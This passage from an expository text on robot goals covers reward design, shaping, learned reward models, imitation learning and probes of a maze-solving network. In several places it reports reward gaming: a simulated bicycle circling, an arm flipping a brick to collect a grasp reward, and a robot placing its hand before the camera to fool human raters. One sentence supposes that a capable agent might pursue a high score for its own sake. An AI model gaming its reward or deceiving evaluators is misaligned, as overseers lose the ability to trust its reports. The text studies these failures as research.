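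The reply works for any task that depends on the agent's own past, provided someone can work out what to remember. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* describes algorithms that learn from experience what to remember. Memory doesn't help with the café's limit on breakages, because the limit applies to an average over many possible shifts, and the history of one shift doesn't determine that average.

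### Sparse rewards and bonuses

A reward can express the goal correctly and still be nearly useless for training, as the switch puzzle showed. Rewards that change only when the agent succeeds are called sparse. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) observe that sparse rewards are the natural way to specify many tasks, but that finding any reward gets exponentially harder with the length of the task and the number of ways the robot can move.

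Shaping, in which the designer adds bonuses for progress, is an older remedy than relabelling missed goals. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) show how a sensible bonus can go wrong. In the example, a bicycle has to pass through four positions in a row to reach a goal. Each move forwards or backwards gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move forwards.

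| | No bonus | +3 for each forward move | Potential-based bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One move forwards | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move backwards | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One loop, forwards and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal from the first position | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One loop, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |

With the simple bonus, each loop earns a point, so the agent always scores higher by looping once more before finishing. Klassen quotes a case from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal and didn't penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

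The last column applies a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, so moving forwards earns 3 and moving back loses 3. Wiewiora (2003) compares the potential to the height of a landscape. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as much as they have descended, and likewise no cycle of states earns a net bonus.

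Ng and colleagues proved that such a bonus never changes which policy is best. The proof is short if one adds up the bonuses along a whole run:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term. In an endless run with γ below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That number depends only on where the run started, which the agent can't influence, so the bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount. In the bicycle example, every route from the first position to the goal gains exactly 9 points. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, can make a worse policy earn the highest return unless the designer knows more about the environment.

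The best choice of Φ is the value function, because the shaping reward would then reflect how much better off the agent had become at each step. A designer who already had that function wouldn't need to train the agent, so in practice people use rough estimates, such as the negative distance to the goal. The theorem only concerns which policy is best, and training may still fail to find that policy. For example, if Φ rises as the gripper approaches the coaster, the arm loses points when it detours round the mug, and it may avoid the detour if it hasn't yet learned that this leads to more reward later.

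### The Lego brick

The flipped Lego brick from the first section comes from an experiment in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained a simulated arm to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm never learned the full task when it was rewarded only for stacked bricks, so the researchers added rewards for the stages along the way.

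| Stage | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| The fingertips are around the first brick | 0.125 |
| The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| The bricks are stacked | 1 |

They also tried adding smaller rewards that rose smoothly as the hand approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second. When both bricks started on the table, the arm learned to stack them only if training included all of these rewards.

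The 3 cm rule was a test for grasping, since a brick that high had to be in the gripper. But in one version the software measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which DeepMind (2020) identifies as its bottom face. The arm flipped the brick over, which put that face on top, and collected the grasping reward without holding anything. An arm that did this after 30 steps could collect 0.25 per step for the remaining 120 steps, a total reward of 30.

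At those rates stacking earns four times as much reward per step as a flipped brick, so flipping isn't the best policy even under the faulty reward. The circling bicycle had found the policy with the highest return, whereas an arm that flips bricks has learned to collect a smaller, easier reward and no longer explores enough to find the larger one. Popov and colleagues saw the same problem in an arm that had grasped the brick properly but wouldn't stack it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In a rough calculation with 100 steps left, holding on earns 25. If letting go leads to a stack one time in ten and otherwise to nothing, it earns about 10 on average. Letting go earns more than holding on only if over a quarter of attempts succeed, and the arm can't improve its success rate without making those attempts.

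Potential-based bonuses would reward the flip only once, and turning the brick back would subtract as much as the flip had added. Popov and colleagues instead started the arm at random points along successful runs of an already trained controller, so some attempts began with the brick almost in place. The plain reward for stacked bricks was then enough, and every training run succeeded within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. This method requires somebody or something that can already do the task.

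### Rewards learned from pictures

Popov's rewards used the exact positions of the bricks, which a simulator provides but a real robot has to measure. A classifier trained on pictures of success avoids the need for these measurements, as in the mug experiment. Singh describes two other tasks in which a classifier provided the reward. In one, an arm had to drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles. When it was rewarded for bringing the gripper closer to its final position, the arm moved there in a straight line and didn't drape the cloth. It succeeded when the classifier provided the reward. In the other task, an arm had to put a book on a shelf with several empty slots. The example pictures showed the book in different slots, and the arm learned to use whichever was convenient, usually the nearest.

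People can also supply the training data by comparing results, which is often easier than scoring them. A person watches two short video clips of the robot and says which is better. Software then fits a reward function to many such answers, a method that Christiano and colleagues applied to deep networks in 2017. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the function assigns to the two clips, the usual assumption is that the person prefers A with probability

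P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

If the current function gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the predicted probability that the person will choose A is 73%. Training adjusts the function to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. Only the difference between the totals matters, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the prediction. The formula allows for careless answers because it never gives either choice a probability of zero. But it treats mistakes as random, and a robot can learn to cause them. Krakovna and colleagues mention a robot that placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

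*GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) replaces the person with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. Given two camera images, the model picks the one closer to finishing a task such as "open the drawer". The system keeps up to ten of the most promising images and rates them with the Elo system from chess, which uses the same curve as the formula above in different units. One wrong answer changes a rating only slightly, and later comparisons can correct it. The reward is based on how close the robot is, in learned features, to the top-rated image. On seven simulated tasks, the average success rate was about 95%, compared with about 45% for the best competing method. The person gives the goal in words, but the reward that trains the policy comes from a goal image that the robot found on its own.

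### Reward models for real robots

Researchers now want one network that can score any task on any robot. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains two vision-language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to score progress from 1 to 5, given the instruction and a video of the whole attempt.

Lee and colleagues started from public robot recordings, the largest collection of which has about a million demonstrations. These recordings show mostly successes, so a network trained on them alone would see few failures. Lee and colleagues therefore made failures out of successes in two ways. They reversed hindsight relabelling by keeping a video and changing its instruction, so that a successful "put the mug on the coaster" became a failed "put the mug on the shelf". They also cut videos short, before the task was finished. The training set has 45,000 scored episodes, and a separate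 test set has 2,831 human-checked episodes from 14 types of robot.

Before building the full dataset, they tested in simulation how much a reward model's accuracy matters, measured by the average gap between predicted and true scores. Across models and tasks, accuracy correlated strongly with the success of the policies trained on the models (r = 0.83). A model trained to judge only success or failure produced much worse policies than one trained to judge progress. The simulator's true success signal worked well, so the weakness lay in learning to recognise success, not in using a yes-or-no reward.

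None of the 22 models Lee and colleagues compared did well on every kind of task. Their own two came first and fourth, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. Real robots trained with rewards from their 8-billion-parameter model succeeded more often than those trained with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The results were considerably closer to those with rewards from a person, though a person's rewards still worked better. Their benchmark scores each attempt as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a model can follow an arm that drops the mug and picks it up again. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) offers a benchmark for that problem.

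A model can be accurate on recorded videos and still fail as a reward, because a robot in training learns to do whatever scores well. Biza, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards*, show this with a model that had learned from videos to estimate how near a picture is to the goal. The model gave a high score to an arm in the right final pose with no cube in its gripper. They report that agents tend to find states that wrongly score well, because these are easier to reach than the real goal. Training the model further on the robot's new experience in the ordinary way didn't fix the problem.

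Their method takes the last frames of each failed attempt and trains the model to give them low scores, much as Singh's method does with its classifier. The robot needs a separate signal to identify which attempts failed. In the real-world experiments, that signal came from other pretrained networks, such as a vision-language model that answered yes or no when asked whether a kettle was open.

Biza and colleagues turn the score into a bonus of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), whereas the bonus in Ng and colleagues' theorem is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Leaving out γ makes only a small difference. A robot that stays in a wrong pose with a score of 0.9 gets a bonus of 0 per step, and the theorem's formula with γ = 0.99 would give it −0.009. Some earlier methods used the score itself as the reward, which would give the robot 0.9 per step for staying there.

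In simulation, the method solved about twice as many tasks as other methods that learn a reward from videos. On real robots, a Spot quadruped with an arm learned to open a drawer, and a tabletop arm learned to pick up a soft toy and to open a kettle by pressing its button. Training took one to two hours, and it failed when the robots had only the sparse reward. Across training runs, Spot learned four ways to open the drawer, including by the handle and by the top edge. When training also used recorded demonstrations, it always learned to use the handle. A reward doesn't specify how the robot should reach the goal, which is an advantage if the owner only wants the drawer open but a drawback if one of the ways of opening it scratches it.

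### The written reward as evidence

All these methods try to get a better reward. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed instead that the robot should trust its reward less. Their method, inverse reward design, treats the reward that the designer wrote as evidence about the one the designer intended. It assumes that the designer wrote the reward with particular training conditions in mind, and probably chose one that leads to good behaviour there. In symbols,

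P(written | intended) ∝ exp(β × intended return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training),

where β measures how careful the designer is. Bayes's rule then turns this into a probability for each possible intended reward.

Suppose a robot carries mugs across a table, and its written reward doesn't mention laptops. The designer may not care whether the robot carries mugs over a laptop, or may count it as a loss of 5. Before looking at the reward, the robot assigns each possibility a probability of one half. Carrying a mug by the direct route is worth 10, and going round the laptop is worth 9.

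If the training table had a laptop on it, the lack of a penalty is evidence that the designer doesn't care about laptops. For a designer who cared, the robot would have taken the direct route without a penalty, for an intended return of 5, and the detour with one, for a return of 9. With β = 1, such a designer would leave out the penalty only 1.8% of the time, since e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁹) = 0.018. A designer who didn't care would leave it out 73% of the time. The probability that the designer cares therefore falls from 50% to about 2.4%, and the robot takes the direct route.

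If there was no laptop in training, a reward with the penalty and one without it would have produced the same behaviour. The penalty's absence from the written reward is then no evidence about whether it was intended, and the probability that it was stays at 50%. When the robot later encounters a laptop, the direct route has an expected reward of 7.5 and the detour 9, so the robot takes the detour. A robot that maximised the written reward would have carried the mug over the laptop in both cases.

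The method depends on strong assumptions. The robot needs an accurate model of the training conditions and of how designers choose rewards. The intended reward has to be among the candidates it considers, so a robot that can't represent laptops can't represent uncertainty about them either. If the designer never watched the trained robot and missed a problem that was already there, the method draws the wrong conclusion with high confidence. The original experiments used small simulated maps with unfamiliar terrain, which are far simpler than a kitchen.

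### Whether a trained agent aims at reward

Researchers also disagree about whether reward is the trained agent's goal or only shaped the agent during training. Those who hold the second view point out that the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever in the network led to highly rewarded actions. The network usually has no input for the reward, and engineers can stop calculating it once training ends. The arm would still push mugs onto coasters.

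Those who describe the agent as a reward maximiser reply that the description predicts behaviour well, because engineers choose training algorithms for their ability to produce policies that collect reward. It even predicts odd behaviour, such as the pose that fooled Singh's classifier. Some add that a very capable agent might figure out how its training works and pursue a high score for its own sake, since that strategy would do well under any reward function.

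The exploits don't show whether an agent represents its reward, because an arm that once happened on the odd pose and received a high score would learn to repeat it either way. Changing the reward function without retraining is more informative. If a planner uses a reward model to score the futures it predicts, replacing that model changes the planner's behaviour at once, so the planner has a goal inside it by the test of a replaceable part. A policy network like the mug arm's would behave as before until somebody retrained it.

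## The view that a goal is inferred from what a teacher does

Someone who can't write a reward function for a task can often demonstrate the task on camera. Researchers in learning from demonstrations start from such recordings. They take the robot's goal to be whatever best explains what the teacher did, and the robot's software has to infer it.

### Movements, end state and reasons

Suppose a teacher carries a mug of coffee across a room and puts it on a coaster, walking round a rug that lies on the direct route. A robot could learn several things from a recording of this, including the teacher's movements, the end state (the mug on the coaster), and the teacher's reasons, which may include keeping coffee off the rug. A robot that learned only the end state might cross the rug on its first trip. If somebody rearranged the room, a robot that copied the movements would behave differently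 from one that acted on the reasons.

| What the robot takes | If someone moves the coaster | If someone moves the rug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Movements | Puts the mug down where the coaster was | Makes the same detour as before |
| End state | Puts the mug on the coaster | Takes the shortest route, even across the rug |
| Reasons | Puts the mug on the coaster | Goes round the rug in its new position |

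### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning, the most common method, copies movements. Software splits each recording into pairs, each with an observation and the action the teacher took next, and trains a policy to produce that action from that observation. In the simplest version, training minimises

Σ ‖π(oₜ) − aₜ‖²,

where π(oₜ) is the policy's action at step *t* and aₜ is the teacher's. The formula doesn't mention a goal. A policy cloned only from recordings of the coaster task has no part that a person could change to send the mug to a shelf, unless the designer adds a goal image or an instruction as an extra input.

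Squared error works poorly when teachers disagree. If the mug passes left of a laptop in half the recordings and right of it in the other half, the action with the smallest average error is in the middle, over the laptop. Many newer policies avoid this by learning a probability distribution over actions and drawing one from it. Diffusion policies, for example, start with random numbers and refine them in steps into one plausible action.

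Compounding errors are a more stubborn problem. The policy trains only on observations from the teacher's runs. After a mistake, the arm is in a position slightly different from any in the recordings, where the policy is more likely to make another mistake. If the policy makes a mistake at one step in a thousand in positions like those in the recordings, its error rate after the first mistake will be higher than that.

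| Length of run | Average bad steps if it recovers at once | Average bad steps if it never recovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 steps | 0.2 | 18.8 |

Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that, in the worst case, the damage from a cloned policy's mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. If the policy can't recover from its mistakes, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the damage. A year later, with Gordon, they proposed having the policy control the robot while the teacher records what the right action would have been at each step, so that the training data include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. Other designers have the policy commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, which leaves fewer decisions that can go wrong.

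Many laboratories collect more demonstrations. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) report that one earlier system used about 26,000 demonstrations for 100 tasks and another used about 130,000 for 744 tasks.

### Motions that settle at a goal

Movement models deal with drift by building a resting point into the motion. *Task Generalization with Stability Guarantees via Elastic Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2023) starts with recordings in which a person guides the arm by hand. Software then fits a rule *f* that gives a velocity for every position of the gripper:

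ξ̇ = f(ξ), with ‖ξ − ξ*‖ → 0 as time goes on.

Here ξ is the gripper's position, ξ̇ is its velocity, and ξ* is the goal, a single point in space. The condition on the right means that the gripper ends up at ξ* wherever it starts.

One way to guarantee this is to build *f* from several linear rules Aₖ, blended with positive weights wₖ that depend on position and add up to 1:

ξ̇ = Σ wₖ(ξ) Aₖ (ξ − ξ*).

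If each rule on its own always brings the gripper closer to ξ*, any blend of them does too, though the path can curve. For example, a rule might move the gripper towards the goal at 1 cm/s for every centimetre of distance, and sideways at 2 cm/s for every centimetre. From 10 cm away, the gripper starts at 10 cm/s towards the goal and 20 cm/s sideways, then spirals in. The sideways motion doesn't affect the distance to the goal, which falls to about 0.5 cm after three seconds.

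A shove during the motion only gives the gripper a new starting point, so errors don't compound as they can in a cloned policy. The goal also passes the test of being replaceable, because a person can move ξ* and the gripper will settle at the new point. Putting a peg in a hole also requires the peg to arrive from the right direction, so the 2023 method reshapes the whole motion when the hole shifts or turns, without a new demonstration. But ξ* is a position of the gripper, not of the mug, so the gripper still settles there if the mug slips out on the way.

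A motion that suits one robot may be impossible for another with different joints. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, have built a framework called Kinematic Intelligence to address this problem. According to EPFL's *How to teach the same skill to different robots* (2026), they used motion capture to record people placing, pushing and throwing objects, and converted the recordings into general movement strategies. They also classified robot designs by how far the joints can move and which positions a robot must avoid to remain stable. The framework uses this classification to adapt a strategy to a particular robot.

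In the main experiment, a person pushed a wooden block off a conveyor belt onto a workbench, placed it on a table and threw it into a basket. Three commercial robots reproduced the sequence, each doing some of the steps, and they still succeeded when the researchers changed which robot did which step. The idea of a goal as a resting point fits throwing less well, because the block lands after the hand has let go. The hand's position and velocity at release determine where it lands.

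*KITE* (2026) makes a similar division with trained networks. One network turns the scene into a code for the intended interaction, and this code doesn't depend on the robot's body. Another learns to turn the code into a motion for a particular robot from a description of that robot's links and joints. A new robot needs such a description but no demonstrations of its own.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

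Unlike these methods, inverse reinforcement learning tries to estimate why the teacher moved as they did, by looking for a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

To answer that, the software needs a model of how teachers choose. If it assumed that teachers always pick the best option, one careless step could rule out the correct reward function. The usual model is a noisily rational teacher, who picks better options more often but not always:

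P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) / Σ exp(β × reward of each option).

β measures how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and when β is large the teacher almost always picks the best option. With β = 1, the formula is the same as the one for people comparing two video clips, applied to a choice between actions.

Suppose the short route to the coaster crosses the rug and has a reward of −1, the long route avoids the rug and has a reward of −2, and the teacher takes the long route. The robot considers two possibilities, that the rug is harmless and that crossing it lowers the reward by a further 3. β is 1.

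| | Reward for the short route | Reward for the long route | Probability of going round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rug is harmless | −1 | −2 | e⁻² / (e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 0.27 |
| Crossing costs 3 more | −4 | −2 | e⁻² / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²) = 0.88 |

If the robot started with even odds, Bayes's rule gives a probability of 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 77%, that the rug matters. A second detour would raise it to 91%. If the teacher had crossed the rug on the first trip, the probability would have fallen to 14%.

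The result can change what the robot does where it has no demonstration. Suppose another room has the same kind of rug, and going round it costs 3. At even odds, crossing has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, so the robot would cross. After watching the teacher, the expected cost is 1 + 0.77 × 3 = 3.3, so it goes round. Copying the teacher's movements would be useless in the new room, and a picture of the mug on the coaster would give the robot no information about the rug.

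The strength of the conclusion depends on β. With β = 3, the same detour raises the probability to 95%, because a careful teacher would rarely take a longer route without a reason. With β = 0.1, it rises only to 54%. A robot that overestimates its teacher's care will therefore mistake careless actions for deliberate ones.

With more recordings, the software can estimate the cost of the rug instead of choosing between two values. Write *c* for the extra cost of a crossing. A small increase in *c* improves the fit to the recordings in proportion to

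β × (predicted crossings − observed crossings).

If *c* is zero and β is 1, the formula predicts that the teacher will cross the rug on 73% of trips. If the teacher crosses on only 10%, the software raises *c* to about 3.2, where the prediction is also 10%. If the teacher never crosses, the software will keep raising *c* unless it has a limit or a prior estimate of the usual value for rugs. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues applied the same principle of matching predictions to observed behavior to whole routes.

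For two routes, the predictions take one line of arithmetic. For a robot arm, the options are all the motions the arm could make, and the software has to work out or sample what a teacher would do under each candidate reward, so the method takes much more computation than cloning. The method also assumes that the teacher knew about the short route and rejected it. The candidates have to include the right reason. A dog asleep on the rug would explain the detour just as well, and mathematicians have proved that one reward function can't be identified from behaviour alone.

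### Physical corrections

A person can also teach a robot by pushing its arm while it works. A controller that holds the arm to a planned path treats a push as a disturbance and counteracts it. In 2017 Bajcsy and colleagues proposed treating the push as evidence about the reward, reasoning that people don't usually push a robot that is doing what they want.

The calculation is the same as for the rug. Suppose an arm is carrying a mug high above a table, and pushing the arm down takes an effort of 1. If the person doesn't mind the height, pushing has a reward of −1 and leaving the arm alone has a reward of 0, so the probability of a push is 0.27. If the person does mind, and leaving the arm alone has a reward of −3, the probability is 0.88. If the robot starts with even odds that the person minds, a push again raises the probability to 77%. If the person watches and does nothing, it falls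 to 14%, so a robot can also learn from being left alone. After a push, the robot should keep the mug low for the rest of the task and on later tasks, without the person having to hold it there.

However, someone who pushes the arm down may also accidentally move it sideways or tilt the mug, and the robot may infer that the person wanted those changes too. In a follow-up a year later, Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot revise only one part of its reward estimate for each push. This makes the robot less likely to learn from accidental movements, but a person who wants the arm both lower and further from the laptop has to push at least twice.

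### Replaying one demonstration

A factory or household robot would be more useful if it could start a new task after one demonstration, with no further training. Copying the demonstrated movements can be enough if the robot first reaches the right starting position. In *Coarse-to-Fine Imitation Learning*, Johns (2021) recorded one demonstration of each of eight everyday tasks and noted the gripper's position relative to the object when the interaction began. The robot then moved its wrist camera around the object by itself to collect training pictures, and learned to find that position again. To do the task, it moved there in a straight line and replayed the recorded velocities.

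Dreczkowski and colleagues extended this idea to a thousand tasks with a system called MT3, and removed the training for each new task. A person records only the interaction, such as the few seconds in which a plug goes into a socket. When the robot gets a task, the software uses a written description only to find recordings of the same skill, then picks the one whose object is closest in shape and position to the object in front of the robot. It estimates how the object has moved or turned compared with the recording, moves the gripper to the corresponding place, and replays the recorded motion.

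In 3,450 trials, Dreczkowski and colleagues compared MT3 with policies that cloned some or all of the motion. MT3 with three demonstrations per task outperformed every alternative with 50. Because MT3 replays a demonstrated motion, it makes no new decisions once the motion has begun, which avoids the compounding errors of a cloned policy. The researchers expect a policy that clones the entire motion to overtake MT3 given enough demonstrations, because it was improving fastest between 10 and 50 demonstrations while the methods that split the motion were levelling off.

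They then spent 17 hours recording one demonstration for each of 1,000 tasks, using 402 objects in total. The robot succeeded in 78% of trials on these tasks, with the objects in new positions among 5 to 20 other objects. On 100 further tasks with objects that were not in the recordings, it succeeded in 68% of trials. Each task had only two trials, so the averages are much more reliable than the result for any one task.

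Replay works well for tasks such as wiping and stirring, where a centimetre makes little difference. It works poorly for hanging up small keys, because the robot can't correct an error of a few millimetres once the motion has started. The software also compares overall shapes, so it can overlook a kettle's spout and approach the kettle from the wrong side. If a new object needs a motion halfway between two recordings, MT3 has to pick one of them.

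### A demonstration as an input

*One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017) instead trains a network to follow demonstrations in general. During training, the network receives one demonstration of a task as input and learns to behave like a good policy for that task. After training on many tasks, it can attempt a new task from one demonstration, with no change to its weights.

Behavior Prompting Policy, a system that Patel and colleagues used to compare forms of goal, is a 2026 example. It takes a recording of pictures and actions from a robot or a handheld gripper. The software cuts the recording into chunks, usually one second long, and one part of the network finds the chunks most relevant to the current picture. Another part turns these chunks and the picture into actions. In training, the network gets one recording of a task and has to reproduce the actions from another recording of the same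 task with the objects in different places, so it can't copy the positions directly.

The researchers trained the network on 2,000 computer-generated drawings and then tested it on copying 50 new drawings by a person, each from one demonstration. Its error was 81% lower than that of a matching policy that received only a picture of the finished drawing. The network followed the demonstration as a series of small goals. When the researchers erased part of a drawing midway through one test, the network's attention jumped from chunk 11 of the demonstration back to chunk 7, which matched what was left on the canvas, and then moved forward again.

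This ability depended more on the variety of training tasks than on the number of recordings per task. Error on new drawings kept falling until the training set had about 1,000 different drawings. The researchers also trained a version on only three ways of folding a sweater. When shown a new demonstration of the fold that starts from the bottom, it succeeded in 15 of 25 trials. In the other ten, it moved competently but made a different fold or switched to one partway through. A version that took commands in words never chose the wrong fold. With so few tasks, the network had apparently learned to fold sweaters well without learning to rely on the demonstration.

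### HOST and learning from a human video

Unlike a handheld gripper, an ordinary video of a person doesn't record actions. The person's hand also looks nothing like a robot's gripper, and the person works at a different speed from the robot. *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), short for "human-to-robot one-shot skill acquisition", describes a system that can attempt a new task from one such video.

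HOST trains on pairs of recordings of the same task, and the software first has to find which frames in the two recordings correspond. An alignment network turns each frame into 128 numbers, which should be similar for frames from the same stage of the task. Nobody labels the stages. Instead, the software looks for the cheapest way to match the recordings from beginning to end without going backwards in either. It fills in a table in which R(i, j) is the lowest total cost of getting as far as frame *i* of the video and frame *j* of the robot's recording:

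R(i, j) = c(i, j) + min[R(i−1, j−1), R(i−1, j), R(i, j−1)].

Here c(i, j) is high if the numbers for the two frames differ greatly. The three terms in the brackets stand for moving forward in both recordings, only in the video, or only in the robot's recording. One second of a person's movement can therefore match three seconds of the robot's. The actual system uses a smooth approximation of the minimum so that the network can be trained on the result. Training also requires that going from a frame to its best match and back lead to the original frame.

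Chen and colleagues checked the alignment against moments that people had marked by hand. On average, matching frames by clock time was off by 7.9% of the task's length, and the alignment network was off by 0.6%.

The alignment determines what HOST's main network learns to predict. Most policies learn to predict a fixed number of the robot's next steps, whatever the video shows. HOST instead learns to predict the robot's steps that match the next stretch of the video. Suppose frames 2, 3 and 4 of the video match steps 5, 7 and 12 of the robot's recording. When the robot is at step 5, an ordinary policy would learn to predict steps 5, 6 and 7, but HOST learns to predict steps 5, 7 and 12.

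When the robot attempts a new task, the network makes three predictions in order.

1. It estimates how far the robot has got within a section of the video.
2. It generates pictures of what the robot's own cameras should show as the task continues. If the video shows a hand about to lower a mug, the pictures show the robot's gripper lowering the mug that is in front of it.
3. It generates 32 actions that should make those pictures come true.

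The arm carries out all 32 actions, HOST advances the section of video to match the estimated progress, and the cycle repeats. The generated images serve the same purpose as the intermediate goal images that helped Alrasheed and colleagues' planner, but HOST makes its own from a video of someone else's kitchen or workbench.

Recordings of a person and a robot doing the same task are rare. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the network mostly on pairs of robot recordings, using one recording in each pair in place of the human video. They formed these pairs from 193,462 robot recordings covering 229 tasks. They then trained the network on 5,847 human videos paired with robot recordings. A version trained without the robot pairs did poorly.

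The researchers tested HOST on a pair of six-jointed arms, using 50 tasks that required skills absent from its training. Each task had 20 trials with the objects in random positions. The robot succeeded in at least some trials of every task. On the subset of tasks used to compare methods, HOST succeeded in 62% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the best earlier method that works from a single video and 17% for the best model given only a written instruction. HOST can take an instruction along with the video, so it isn't strictly wordless, but these figures suggest that its success depends mostly on the video.

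The researchers also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed.

| Version | Success on new tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Receives the whole video, predicts a fixed number of next steps | 21% |
| Receives the section of video that matches by clock time | 29% |
| Receives the section that matches by progress | 45% |
| Also predicts the steps that match the video | 62% |

In another comparison, a version that went straight from the video to actions succeeded 34% of the time. Estimating progress before choosing actions raised this to 43%, and predicting pictures alongside the actions raised it to 55%. The full version, which generated the pictures first and derived the actions from them, succeeded 62% of the time. Turning the teacher's behaviour into goals as the robot's own cameras would see them evidently works much better than translating it directly into movements.

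The usual alternative is to retrain a robot model on each new task. The best retrained model reached 56% success with 50 robot demonstrations per task, and collecting the data and retraining took four to five hours per task. Afterward, it kept only 43% of its earlier success on seven tasks it had already learned. HOST's weights don't change, so it doesn't forget earlier tasks. Chen and colleagues report that HOST learns a skill in 29 seconds on average, but this counts only the time to record the video, not the original training. When a person moved an object during the task, success fell by 9 percentage points.

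Two companies report similar results for their own models. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* (2026) reports success on 66% of steps in unseen tasks from one video, with people stepping in after failures. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 59% success on ten short tasks from one demonstration.

A video doesn't record how hard the teacher pressed. Chen and colleagues suggest recording contact forces with tactile gloves, and *Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026) adds the changing forces to a robot's demonstration. A video also doesn't record why the teacher did something. HOST follows the procedure it is shown and never estimates a reward, so it can't tell a detour that protects a rug from one made out of habit.

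## Whether trained controllers represent their targets

A person can swap the goal image in a planner that uses one, but a policy network that learned from reward or imitation has no obvious place for a target. No engineer decided what any of its millions of weights stands for. If such a network stores its target, researchers should be able to read the target from its activations, the numbers it computes for each observation, and redirect the machine by changing them. This would extend the test of a replaceable part to networks whose parts nobody has labelled.

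### Reading activations and changing them

To test what a network represents, researchers usually fit a linear probe. They run the network on many observations without changing its weights, record the activations at one layer, and note some fact about each case, such as the position of a mug. They then fit a weighted sum of the activations to predict that fact, and test the predictions on cases they held back.

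A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose one layer of a mug-pushing network has only two activations, the mug's distance from the coaster in centimetres and the mug's brightness. The next layer sets the gripper's speed to half the first activation and ignores the second. Probes can read both values perfectly, but adding 4 to the first activation speeds the gripper up by 2 cm/s, while adding 4 to the second does not change its speed.

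A probe can also compute something that the network itself doesn't. A camera image contains the mug's position, so a powerful enough probe could calculate it from any layer that passes the image along. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and often fit another one to the raw observation for comparison. Experiments that edit activations also need a control, usually a random change of the same size, because a large enough change to almost any activations will disrupt behaviour.

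### A maze network that tracks cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a representation of the target inside a network that another team had trained to find cheese in simulated mazes. The network has 3.5 million weights and chooses each move based on a small picture of the maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

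The network's choice between the cheese and the corner is partly predictable. In about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the two separate, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing cheese. When the walking distance was the same, the network was more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line.

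About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16, called channels. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels track the cheese, with high values at its position. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with the ones from a different maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the preferred move still changed in 11%, which means the channels carry more than the cheese's position.

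When the researchers set a single activation in one channel to 5.5, the network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese, chose a target square, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading straight there. The average over all squares in 13-by-13 mazes was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. If every move on a ten-move route had a probability of 0.695, the network would have only about a 3% chance of completing it without a wrong turn. The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

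They also recorded how the activations differ between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, and in some mazes it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the difference changed nothing. These results suggest that the channels encode where the cheese is, and that the tendency to approach it comes from later, unedited weights. The edit is more like warming a thermostat's sensor than turning its dial. It changes the network's behavior, but someone who wanted the network to seek something other than cheese still wouldn't know what to change.

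### Routes inside a Sokoban player

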